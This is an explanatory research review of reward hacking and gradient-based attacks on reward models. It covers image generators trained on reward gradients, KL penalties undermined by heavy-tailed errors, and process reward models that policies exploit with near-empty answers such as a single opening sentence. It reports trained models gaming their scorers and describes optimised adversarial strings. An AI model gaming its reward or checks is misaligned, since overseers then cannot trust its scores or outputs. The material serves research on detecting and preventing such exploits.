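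Training against gradient-guided swaps protected the reward model from crude edits almost as well as from the gradient-guided swaps themselves. At the strongest setting, crude edits succeeded 30.3% of the time and gradient-guided swaps 42.0%. Masked-model swaps still succeeded 89.7% of the time, though the training raised the average number of steps they needed from 49 to 140.

Shifts in the token vectors use the gradient most directly, and they gave the least protection of the four. At two of the three strengths tested, they made the reward model more likely to prefer a response with an irrelevant sentence in it, which it did about 4% of the time. This fits the rest of the evidence that a scorer's response to small continuous changes is a poor guide to its response when whole words change.

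The masked-model column is the most worrying for reinforcement learning, because a policy's output is much more like fluent edits than scrambled characters. If a developer hardened a reward model with gradient attacks and then tested it the same way, the test would show a large improvement, but mostly against text that a policy rarely writes.

### Policies trained on the hardened reward models

Even so, the combined training seems to have helped in reinforcement learning. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using reward models of the same sizes. The reward models were either ordinary or hardened with the combined training at medium or high strength. Each run sampled four responses per prompt and used a KL penalty with β at 0.01 or 0.02. Policies trained on hardened reward models generally moved less far from their starting point per token, and they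 moved least when the hardening was at high strength.

They then had Gemini 3 Flash compare the 8-billion-parameter policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, showing each pair in both orders.

| Hardening | β | Hardened wins | Ties | Ordinary wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

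All four differences are statistically significant but small, at most 0.1 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Ordinary reward models already gave most of the benefit. With β at 0.01, the policy trained with an ordinary reward model beat the untrained model 55.5% to 39.2%, and the policy trained with the strongly hardened version beat it 57.7% to 37.3%.

The improvement probably doesn't come from better judgement of ordinary responses, because the strongly hardened reward model averaged 67.1% across two standard benchmarks and the ordinary one averaged 66.9%. A natural explanation is that policies trained with the hardened model exploited its errors less, and their smaller drift is consistent with this. But a policy can also drift less because it has less reward to gain by changing, and the final comparison relies on another LLM judge, which may have weaknesses of its own.

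The natural way to measure how much of this benefit comes from the gradient, rather than from the other kinds of training, would be to compare against a reward model hardened only with crude edits, which don't require a gradient. This would not take much compute. The combined training of a 3-billion-parameter reward model took about nine hours on four H100 GPUs, and training a policy of the same size against it took about 20 hours on four smaller GPUs.

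## What happens when the generator is trained on the reward's gradient?

A gradient adds little on text because swapping a token is a large step. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so image generators avoid this problem, and some developers train them directly on the gradient of a reward model's score, a method called differentiable reward fine-tuning. Like a gradient attack, this method uses the reward model's internals, but it changes the generator's weights instead of a single input, and the reward model only scores images that the generator makes.

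### From the score back to the weights

Most current image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a few dozen steps. At each step, a neural network takes the noisy picture and the prompt and predicts how to make the picture cleaner. If the process adds no further noise along the way, the final image x is a fixed function of the starting noise z, the prompt c and the weights θ:

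x = F_θ(z, c)

A small change to a weight changes the image slightly, and a small change to the image changes the score slightly. The chain rule multiplies the two effects:

∇_θ r = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_x r

The factor ∇_x r has one entry for each pixel value, and a white-box attacker would use the same entries to alter the image. The other factor converts changes to pixels into changes to weights. Training averages the product of the two factors over many prompts and samples of starting noise.

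The policy gradient estimates the slope of the same average score from A(x) ∇_θ log π(x). It doesn't need the reward model's weights, but it needs a probability for each image, which a fixed function does not provide. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) explains that Flow-GRPO, a widely used version of GRPO for image generators, therefore adds fresh noise at every step. Each step is then a random draw with a known probability.

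Suppose a picture has a single brightness value x = θ + 0.1z, where z is standard normal noise, θ is currently 0 and the score is 3x. The reward gradient is exactly 3 for every sample. The policy-gradient estimate from one sample is 3z², which is 0.03 when z is 0.1 and 12 when z is 2. The average of these estimates approaches 3 only over many samples. With 1,000 independent brightness values and a linear score, averaging about 10,000 samples brings the squared error down to a tenth of the gradient's squared length.

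The reward gradient also shows which small changes to a sampled image would raise its score, even if no image in the batch has those changes. Training can therefore move the generator toward an exploit it has never sampled, provided that the score keeps rising between its current images and the exploit. If low scores surround the exploit, the gradient doesn't make it easier to find.

### DRaFT and its shortcuts

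Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced a method called DRaFT and applied it to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. A training step goes like this:

1. Pick a prompt, draw random noise and generate an image in 50 steps.
2. Score the finished image.
3. Pass the gradient back through the reward model and then through the 50 steps.
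4. Update a small set of added weights, known as LoRA weights, and leave the original network alone.

The third part is difficult because every step back multiplies the gradient by another matrix. If each multiplication lengthened the gradient by 20%, 50 of them would make it about 9,100 times as long. Clark and colleagues found that gradients do explode like this, so they tried passing the gradient through only the last K steps (DRaFT-K). Another variant, DRaFT-LV, uses only the last step. It makes several noisy copies of the finished image, denoises each one and sums their gradients, which reduces the variance of the gradient estimate.

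The table shows the results of training on HPSv2, a reward model that learned from people's choices between images.

| Training | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.270 |
| Gradient through all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| Last 30 steps | 0.312 |
| Last 10 steps | 0.343 |
| Last 5 steps | 0.350 |
| Last step | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |

ReFL, a slightly older method, stops at a random step near the end of generation, predicts the finished image in one jump and scores the prediction. DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast as ReFL. AlignProp is a similar method that also passes gradients through randomly chosen steps.

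The less complete gradient worked better here. Training on the last step alone still changed the whole process, because the generator uses the same weights at every step. When Clark and colleagues used the trained weights for only part of the process, the images changed substantially only if those weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps.

### Is it faster than reinforcement learning?

In 2023, Clark and colleagues used as their reward a predictor that rates the beauty of an image from 1 to 10, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method for image generators, reached a rating of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. DRaFT, which trains the generator on the reward's gradient, maximised the same reward more than 200 times as fast. That advantage is far larger than any that Tamber and colleagues measured on text.

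Newer evidence is mixed. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster method that uses only reward scores. It generates two images from the same starting noise, with slight random differences added during generation, and scores both. It then adjusts every generation step towards the higher-scoring image, by an amount that depends on the gap between the scores. This resembles how Ilyas and colleagues estimated gradients from pairs of scores, but the variation comes from the generator rather than from random noise on the pixels.

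The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a combination of PickScore, another model of human preferences, and a vision-language model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the image matches the caption. They then used a separate benchmark to measure how well the images matched their prompts, and repeated the experiment with the true reward gradient.

| What guides the update | Prompt match after 200 epochs | Best prompt match |
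|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.1 | 79.6 |
| Score differences between paired images | 82.1 | 84.3 |
| Reward gradient instead of score differences | 81.5 | 83.7 |
| Reward gradient passed back through the sampling steps | 66.7 | 68.8 |

Replacing the score differences with the true gradient did not improve the results. One possible reason is that the difference between two generated images always points towards something the generator can make, while the reward gradient also includes changes it can't make. McAllister and colleagues did not test this explanation. Passing the gradient through the whole process also worked badly for Clark and colleagues, so the bottom row is not a fair test of methods like DRaFT-LV.

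The method based on score differences reached a given reward 19 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in GPU time, or 5 times as fast when both used fewer steps. Reinforcement learning on images could therefore be made much faster without the reward's gradient, and some of the 200-fold gap in 2023 probably came from the older method's noise.

Developers of reward-gradient methods still report an advantage. *LeapAlign* (2026), which trains on a shortened two-step version of the sampling process, describes such methods as often faster and more stable than policy gradients. In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues generate the image without tracking gradients, then recompute only a few chosen steps with them, which avoids most of the memory use and the exploding gradients. Their best variant raised the preference score of the generator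 FLUX.1-dev from 0.302 to 0.413 in 300 updates. They compared it only with other reward-gradient methods, and McAllister and colleagues did not test any of the shortened versions, so it is unclear which approach is faster today.

### How image generators hack their rewards

DRaFT's images improved at first, then collapsed into very similar pictures with high scores. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) and *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) showed that reinforcement learning also leads to hacking. The table includes a result from *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), which trained on a reward gradient at different stages of the sampling process.

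| Reward | Training | What the generator learned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty rating | Reward gradient | Nearly the same picture each time | Clark and colleagues |
| Being hard to compress | Reward gradient | Dense texture, and an octopus with more than eight arms | Clark and colleagues |
| PickScore | Reward gradient, late steps only | Overly smooth images | *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* |
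| Human preference score | Reinforcement learning | Oversaturated colours | Hong and colleagues |
| Object detector | Reinforcement learning | Simple scenes centred on the object | Hong and colleagues |
| Legible text | Reinforcement learning | Noisy images with blurry backgrounds | He and colleagues |
| PickScore and caption match | Reinforcement learning | Grid patterns that come and go | McAllister and colleagues |

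Hong and colleagues also saw duplicated limbs and merged objects, such as a human body with a bear's head, under every reward they tried. They then built 202 image pairs in which only one image had such faults. The human preference score favoured the faultless image in just 108 pairs, barely better than chance. It misses these faults so often that a generator could exploit it without using its gradient.

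Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that ReFL and DRaFT hack their rewards more because they have direct access to the gradient. A proper test would compare images at equal scores. The closest evidence is an experiment in which McAllister and colleagues swapped in the true gradient. The best prompt match fell by only half a point, so there was no sign of severe hacking, but this measure could miss distorted limbs or a loss of variety. McAllister and colleagues attribute Flow-GRPO's drift in style to its noisy updates, which push the generator in random directions that don't affect the reward. If they are right, a weaker search can have worse side effects, because it moves the generator further for the same gain in score.

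The runs by Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a reward gradient can stop before hacking becomes serious. Their methods raised the training score and four others. Agreement between HPSv2.1 and PickScore is weak evidence, since both were built from similar image-text models and may share flaws. But the best variant also improved from 63% to 70% on a test that checks the number, colour and position of objects, which would be unlikely if the images were badly degraded.

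Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that hacking in this kind of training is a form of adversarial attack. They measure how far a small, worst-case change to an image could lower its score:

S = r(x) − min r(x + ε), for changes ε of limited size

A large S means the image sits on a sharp peak. When they trained a generator with DRaFT on HPSv2, a higher S went with lower scores from PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67), which were not used in training. Measurements from a single kind of training run can move together just because they all change over time. Their remedy provides better evidence. It computes the gradient after shifting the image, the generator's weights or both in the direction that lowers the score most. Each shift reduced hacking, and the combination worked best. On text, by contrast, Tamber and colleagues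 got the least protection from hardening reward models against small continuous shifts.

### Training a generator to fool a classifier

One of DRaFT's experiments comes close to an ordinary adversarial attack. Clark and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion to draw a bear, a dog or a mouse. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, gave to the class "cat", so the gradient was informative even when that probability was tiny.

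The generator learned to draw animals with cat-like textures and mostly unchanged shapes, whereas a typical gradient attack on a photograph makes changes too small for people to notice. Clark and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies too much on texture, a flaw that ordinary pictures could also trigger.

A generator with access to the gradient can learn to produce some adversarial inputs, but these looked quite different from what an unrestricted attack usually finds. A plausible reason is that an attacker can tailor an invisible pattern to one photograph, while the generator must use the same weights for every starting noise. Clark and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited the patterns the generator could produce. They did not test either explanation.

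The experiment is limited as evidence. Clark and colleagues show example pictures but give no success rate, and they did not train a generator on the same classifier with reinforcement learning. A mouse with cat fur is partly cat-like, so the classifier's answer isn't entirely wrong. Generators can also make stranger images if the reward favors them, as happened with the reward for images that are hard to compress. The result supports the view that the set of inputs a search can try matters even when the search uses a gradient, but it doesn't establish a fixed limit on what a generator can produce.

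### Flawed rewards or maximisation itself?

Clark and colleagues write that reward hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards". Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, disagree and blame the goal of maximising the expected reward. They argue that without a penalty, the generator that best meets this goal makes only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, however accurate the reward model is. Korbak and colleagues make the same argument about language models.

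Clark and colleagues tried to restore variety by randomly switching off parts of the beauty predictor during training, at rates of up to 95%, but the images still collapsed. Jena and colleagues point out that switching parts off only creates a new reward function, which has its own best image.

He and colleagues attribute reward hacking to errors in the reward model. They consider two images that the starting generator makes equally often, and apply the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the worse image scores 0.1 higher and the penalty's weight β is 0.05, for example, the trained generator makes it e², or about 7.4, times as often as the better one. If the reward model ranked the images correctly, the formula would favour the better one. They therefore penalise only images whose scores look suspiciously high compared with those from two other reward models, and report that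 penalising about 10% of images is enough to prevent hacking.

The two sides mostly mean different things by hacking. Jena and colleagues mean a loss of variety, while He and colleagues mean that quality falls as the score rises. Six excellent but nearly identical pictures of an astronaut on a unicorn would count as hacking only in Jena and colleagues' sense. No reward model that scores one image at a time can prevent this, because an image's score doesn't depend on the others. But these pictures aren't exploits, because they deserve their high scores. Where the reward model has a flaw, maximising the score determines how heavily the generator relies on it.

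*TMPO* (2026) also identifies maximisation as the cause, reporting that GRPO collapses to one kind of high-scoring image even with a KL penalty. Its alternative trains the generator to produce each image with probability proportional to an exponential of its reward. This should preserve variety, but a bad image with a high score would still appear often.

*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Reinforcement learning on image generators usually gives every sampling step the same final reward, even though the early steps barely determine the score and the late ones can only adjust details. Training the late steps hard then exaggerates whatever details the reward model scores highly. This fits the finding in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that training only on late steps greatly increased hacking.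 DRaFT's fastest variants save time by training only on the last step, which may also make reward hacking more likely.

The usual remedies limit how much the generator changes. Clark and colleagues found that shrinking the trained weights after training worked better than a KL penalty or stopping training early. Jena and colleagues reported that the best penalty strength varies greatly between generators. With PickScore as the reward, a strength of 10 worked well for the larger Stable Diffusion XL but broke Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1.

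### Why tokens block the gradient

A language model computes its probabilities smoothly but then picks a single token. Suppose it writes "cat" if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.60, and "dog" otherwise. An update that raises the threshold to 0.61 changes the token for 1% of random numbers. For the other 99%, the text and its score stay the same, so the chain rule gives a gradient of zero even though the average score has changed. The policy gradient avoids this problem by differentiating the probability of the text instead of the text itself.

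The drawback is that a whole response shares one score, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it is hard to work out which tokens were responsible for it. A reward gradient would give each token its own signal, so researchers have good reason to look for a way to train on it.

One option is to replace each token with a weighted blend of possible tokens, as in the Gumbel-softmax attacks on scorers. The straight-through version passes a real token forward but computes the gradient as if the model had produced the blend. *UniRL* (2025) uses this version to send gradients through the discrete tokens of an image generator, so the part of the model that interprets images can help train the part that makes them.

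A straight-through gradient can point the wrong way. The toy scorer from the discussion of gradient attacks gives both "ant ant" and "dog ant" a score of −1, so a policy that starts with "dog" with probability p and "ant" otherwise has the same average score for any p. But the slope of the score is 3 at "ant" and −3 at "dog", and the two tokens' values differ by 3. The simplest straight-through gradient for p is therefore +9 whenever the policy writes "ant" and −9 whenever it writes "dog", or 9 − 18p on average. Training would push p towards one half without raising the average score.

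Several recent methods use blended tokens in language models:

- *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) comes closest to DRaFT. It passes a reward model's gradient back to the token probabilities of a language model that fills in masked text. Blends make the reward model less reliable, while real tokens make the gradient less accurate, so the method mixes the two according to how uncertain the language model is. It steers individual outputs and leaves the model's weights unchanged.
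- *SofT-GRPO* (2025) trains a model to reason in blended tokens. It treats the random noise in each blend as the model's action, which gives the blend a probability that GRPO can use.
- *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) gets a usable probability by adding Gaussian noise to the blends.
- *The Weight of Silence* (2026) trains a chess-playing language model with four blended "thought" tokens before its answer. Blending the full vocabulary of about 150,000 words made the output incoherent, so the experiment limited each blend to the 20 most likely tokens.

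The last three train the model's weights but use only the score, not its gradient. None of the four trains a text policy on a reward model's gradient, so they don't show whether such a policy would hack the reward sooner than one trained with GRPO.

The result probably depends on whether the reward model scores blends of tokens or real text. If it scores blends, hacking seems likely to come early, because a blend can outscore every real token, so the policy could earn rewards that no actual text would get. In the straight-through version, the reward model scores only real text, but the gradient is misleading, which might stop the policy from learning much before hacking became a problem.

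## Do gradient attacks and training find the same flaws?

A language policy cannot follow a reward model's gradient through its own tokens, so it has to find exploits by sampling. A gradient attack on text is therefore useful to a developer mainly for predicting what sampling will find. Researchers have documented two ways these predictions fail. The attack may find strings that no policy would write, or it may find nothing in a reward model that the policy then learns to exploit during training.

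### How rare responses can defeat a KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues ran their gradient search on the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to check a theoretical worry about KL penalties. A policy could get a very high average reward by occasionally giving a bad response that the reward model enormously overrates. Because it gives that response only rarely, the policy stays close to the starting policy and the KL penalty is small.

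Whether this works depends on how quickly high scores become rare. Let F(t) be the probability that a response from the starting policy scores above t. Now raise the total probability of those responses to c/t and shrink everything else in proportion. The average reward rises by at least about c, and for large t the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/F(t))

The table shows the divergence for a gain of about 10 points, under two assumptions about F.

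| Responses made more likely | Their new total probability | Divergence if F(t) = 1/t³ | Divergence if F(t) = e^−t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| Scores above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Scores above 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

A distribution is heavy-tailed if F(t), the probability of a value above t, falls more slowly than any exponential, as 1/t³ does. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the starting policy. Their responses need not be any better. When the rewards are light-tailed, limiting the divergence also limits the average reward. If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper limit, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward keeps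 improving as the divergence penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice.

They also simulated the effect by drawing up to 65,536 imaginary responses, each with a true quality and an error, and keeping the one with the highest total. With normally distributed errors, the winner's true quality kept rising with the number of draws. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually rose at first and began to fall after 100 to 1,000 draws. Plain sampling is enough to find errors of this kind, without gradients or training, because extreme values are not very rare in a heavy-tailed distribution.

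### The search on Starling

Kwa and colleagues then studied a real reward model, Starling. Its scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 2-chat looked roughly normal, a light-tailed distribution. But a sample of that size contains almost no information about responses rarer than one in 16,000, so they searched for extreme scores directly, using 1,000 iterations of accelerated coordinate gradient, a faster variant of GCG.

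The best 133-token string they found was close to random. Llama 2-chat assigned it an average log-probability of −10.1 nats per token, compared with −10.4 for picking uniformly from the model's 32,000 tokens.

A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and would gain almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues report a gain of 0.0257 points, but the average scores they print, 0.3329 for ordinary responses and 2.2377 for the string, give 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.019. Their figure would be right if the ordinary average were −0.3329, so the paper probably omits a minus sign.

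Best-of-n sampling shows how much more the same divergence can buy. In this method, the starting policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. For an ordinary response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·u^(n−1), and the divergence from the starting policy is

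KL = ∫ n u^(n−1) · ln(n u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n−1)/n

Picking the better of two responses has a divergence of 0.19 nats, while a divergence of 13.35 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 1.7 million. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1.7 million is about five above. So picking the better of two ordinary responses would raise the score more than the string does, with about a seventieth of the divergence, if ordinary scores have a standard deviation above 0.05 points, which they almost certainly do.

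*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists this formula as an upper bound. The bound can be far too high when a policy often gives the same response. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a bound that accounts for each response's probability. If a policy writes its highest-scoring response half the time, the best of 1,000 samples will almost always be that response. The divergence is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the simple formula gives 5.9. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so the simple formula is close for them.

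No training run draws 1.7 million responses to one prompt, but reinforcement learning can reach the same divergence, 13.35 nats, by shifting the policy a little at each step. Spread over 133 tokens, that is only 0.1 nats per token. A policy can move that far and still write fluent text, which makes the string an even worse use of the divergence.

### One string or a whole class of strings?

A low log-probability alone doesn't show that training could never find such an exploit, because any particular long text is very improbable. If a model writes 133 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 2, the log-probability of that exact text is −92 nats, or about one in 10^40. The model will almost certainly never write that exact text again, but it will write something similar every time. In the same way, training can find the flaw in a reward model that overrates flattery, even though each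 flattering response has a negligible probability, because the policy has so many ways to flatter.

Whether training finds a flaw depends on the total probability of all the responses that trigger it. For the Starling string, this total is probably negligible too if the flaw needs text that looks like the string. If Llama 2-chat gave a combined probability of 5% at each position to all the tokens as unlikely as those in the string, it would write 133 of them in a row about once in 10^173 attempts. The GCG strings in *AdvJudge-Zero* look even less natural, with perplexities of a million or more. But the total for the Starling string could be much larger if a short fragment of it is enough to trigger the flaw, or if the string works by exaggerating something that ordinary text also contains. Kwa and colleagues did not investigate why the string scored well.

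Another experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows that training can find an exploit even when the starting policy is unlikely to produce it. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The reward was the score from a reward model, which stood in for true quality, plus an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the policy wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses used "the" a very large number of times, and the reward passed one billion. They note that capping the rewards would have prevented this.

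The starting policy would essentially never write a response made up mostly of "the". But some of its responses use the word a few more times than others, and training could build on those. To reach the Starling string, training would have to pass through gibberish that a policy writing English would not produce. Zhang and colleagues made such a path possible by scrambling the policy's tokens.

A gradient attack's output can therefore be useful even if no policy would ever write it, provided that the flaw it exploits also has a weaker effect on ordinary text. A developer could check this by choosing a feature of the string, such as repetition or an odd connecting word, and testing whether the policy's own responses score higher when they contain more of it. If they do, training could reinforce that feature.

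### Three tests of process reward models

A developer can also make the opposite mistake and trust a scorer because a gradient attack on it failed. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari et al., ICML 2026) gives the clearest example. It tests three process reward models, which score each step of a solution: Skywork-o1-Open-PRM with 1.5 billion parameters (Skywork-1.5B), its 7-billion-parameter version (Skywork-7B) and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (Qwen-PRM-7B). It uses three kinds of test, though not all of them on every model.

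In the first test, which involved no search, GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench, a collection of worked mathematics problems in which people have marked the first error. Four kinds of edit left the reasoning intact, and four broke either the reasoning or its link to the question. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen-PRM-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
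| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models mostly ignored style, as they should, but reacted unevenly to broken reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models detect fluency rather than check logic. That seems too strong for Qwen-PRM-7B, which lost most of its score when the numbers no longer matched. They also describe Skywork-7B as much better at detecting an unrelated question, although its score fell less on average than Qwen-PRM-7B's.

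The most important result is in the last row, where Qwen-PRM-7B gave nearly the same score with no question. A model whose score barely depends on the question may also give a high score to a response that doesn't try to answer it.

### The gradient attack

For the second test, Tiwari and colleagues took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME competition and searched for a single string of tokens that would raise their average score. The search ran for 1,000 iterations using the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. They then added the string to eight new solutions to problems from the 2025 competition to see whether it raised those scores too.

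The string's position depended on the scorer. A Skywork model's score is the score of the last step, so the string went at the end. Qwen-PRM-7B's score is the lowest of its step scores, and text added after a bad step can't raise that step's score, so the string went between the question and the solution.

| Scorer | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | New solutions, before and after adding 100 tokens |
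|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

One string of 100 tokens raised Skywork-1.5B's scores for flawed solutions almost to the maximum, and it worked nearly as well on problems it had not been optimised for. The optimised strings typically contained formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which a policy writing mathematics often uses, but Tiwari and colleagues did not measure how likely a policy would be to write the full strings.

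The strings raised Skywork-7B's scores by only a few hundredths of a point, and every string lowered Qwen-PRM-7B's scores. Tiwari and colleagues write that Qwen-PRM-7B "resists optimization entirely". A developer who had run only this test would have chosen Qwen-PRM-7B as the safest of the three models to train on.

### Training against the same scorers

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the AIME 2024 problems with GRPO. They used Skywork-1.5B as the reward model in one run and Qwen-PRM-7B in another, but did not train against Skywork-7B.

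With Skywork-1.5B as the scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never got past 3% to 4%, or about one of the competition's 30 problems a year. The gradient attack and training both showed that this scorer was unsafe.

With Qwen-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so the lowest step score is perfect.

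In the Skywork run, the policy kept writing long solutions, so it was less obvious what it had learned. To find out, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its answers to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. If the policy had learned to reason better, the rewording should make no difference.

| Answers to the 2025 problems | Average score from Skywork-1.5B |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
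| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style. In the first test, the same kind of edit lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02, which suggests that training had produced wordings that the scorer rates especially highly. But that test used Skywork-7B, and the smaller Skywork-1.5B may be more sensitive to wording in general. Rewording the untrained policy's answers and scoring them with Skywork-1.5B would have been a better control.

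43% is probably a low estimate of how much of the gain came from exploiting the scorer. The other 57% survived a change of wording, but a policy can also raise its score with features that rewording preserves, such as extra steps or more elaborate methods. Tiwari and colleagues say that the policy learned to produce elaborate but flawed reasoning, and it still got almost every training problem wrong.

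### Why did the gradient attack miss the empty answer?

The attack missed the empty answer mainly because it could only add tokens to a flawed solution, which left every wrong step in Qwen-PRM-7B's input. The policy could leave out the solution altogether. Even a perfect optimiser would have missed the empty answer, because it was never among the attack's candidates.

Scoring only the first sentence of each flawed solution would have exposed the reward model's flaw without a gradient, using one query per solution.

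The exploit also differs from the errors that gradient attacks usually look for. Qwen-PRM-7B had learned to find the first wrong step, and it correctly found none in the sentence. The mistake was using the lowest step score to judge the whole answer. This rule favours short answers even when every step score is accurate. Suppose each step of an attempt at a hard problem has an 80% chance of being free of errors. A ten-step attempt is then error-free 11% of the time, a five-step attempt 33% of the time and a one-step attempt 80% of the time. The policy's reward would have risen each time it shortened its answers, down to the empty answer. This may be why the collapse was so fast, although Tiwari and colleagues did not test it.

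The choice of problems probably increased the exploit's advantage over genuine attempts. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters can rarely solve an AIME problem, so few of those attempts would have earned a high score.

There is also good reason to think that the optimiser failed on Qwen-PRM-7B. When it added one token, the average score fell from 0.658 to 0.355. A line break or a harmless word should have left the score about the same, since making whole solutions wordier changed it by only 0.01. Every token might lower the score in that position, but it's more likely that the search missed the harmless ones. Scoring every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, would settle the question for one-token strings. Skywork-7B's score also fell with one added token, but by less.

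The attack method is a likely cause, since Gumbel-softmax also failed where GCG succeeded in tests by Zou and colleagues. The lowest-score rule also makes the search harder, because the gradient only shows how to improve the step that currently scores worst. Tiwari and colleagues give a related explanation for the resistance, which is that raising one step's score lowers the scores of other steps. If that is right, the rule made Qwen-PRM-7B harder to attack with gradients but easier to exploit in training.

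Tiwari and colleagues also measured the size of the high-scoring region around each string. For Qwen-PRM-7B, the region around the optimised 100-token string was nearly four times as large as the one around random tokens. So the optimised string did better than random tokens, but apparently still worse than adding nothing.

Eight solutions is also a very small sample. Before the attack, Qwen-PRM-7B gave the flawed solutions from 2024 an average score of 0.658 and those from 2025 an average of 0.287, a bigger difference than any the attack produced. If most of its scores are close to 0 or 1, switching one solution from high to low changes the average by about 0.125, and the whole drop from 0.658 to 0.355 amounts to two or three solutions. Tiwari and colleagues also list only one random seed. The starting average of 0.658 is itself a concern, because it means the model was already giving wrong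 solutions high scores before the attack.

The experiment is weak evidence about how well Qwen-PRM-7B withstands gradient attacks in general, because a better optimiser might have broken it. But it shows that a scorer can be unsafe to train on even after a gradient attack on it has failed.

### Other process reward models that accept empty answers

The collapse also occurred with a process reward model other than Qwen-PRM-7B. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Xiong and colleagues trained their own, which was better on average at locating the first error in a solution than any open model they compared it with. Policies trained on its scores alone eventually answered mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. They attribute this to such models processing text from left to right, so the score for an opening remark can't reflect whether a solution follows.

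They also compared two ways of turning step scores into a training signal. Training collapsed at step 25 when they added up the scores, but hacking began only at step 270 when they used approximately the lowest score. The lowest-score rule therefore offers some protection, but hacking eventually occurred in all of their experiments that relied only on the process reward model. Their policies had up to 7 billion parameters and trained on easier problems than the AIME's, which may be why they lasted longer than the policy of Tiwari and colleagues.

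*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast between two process reward models that perform almost identically in ordinary tests. Both started from the same language model and learned from the same worked solutions. The first learned from labels that marked each step as right or wrong, and the second from a language model's judgements of many solutions at once. When the models picked the best of eight answers to each problem, average accuracy was 60.0% with the first and 60.1% with the second.

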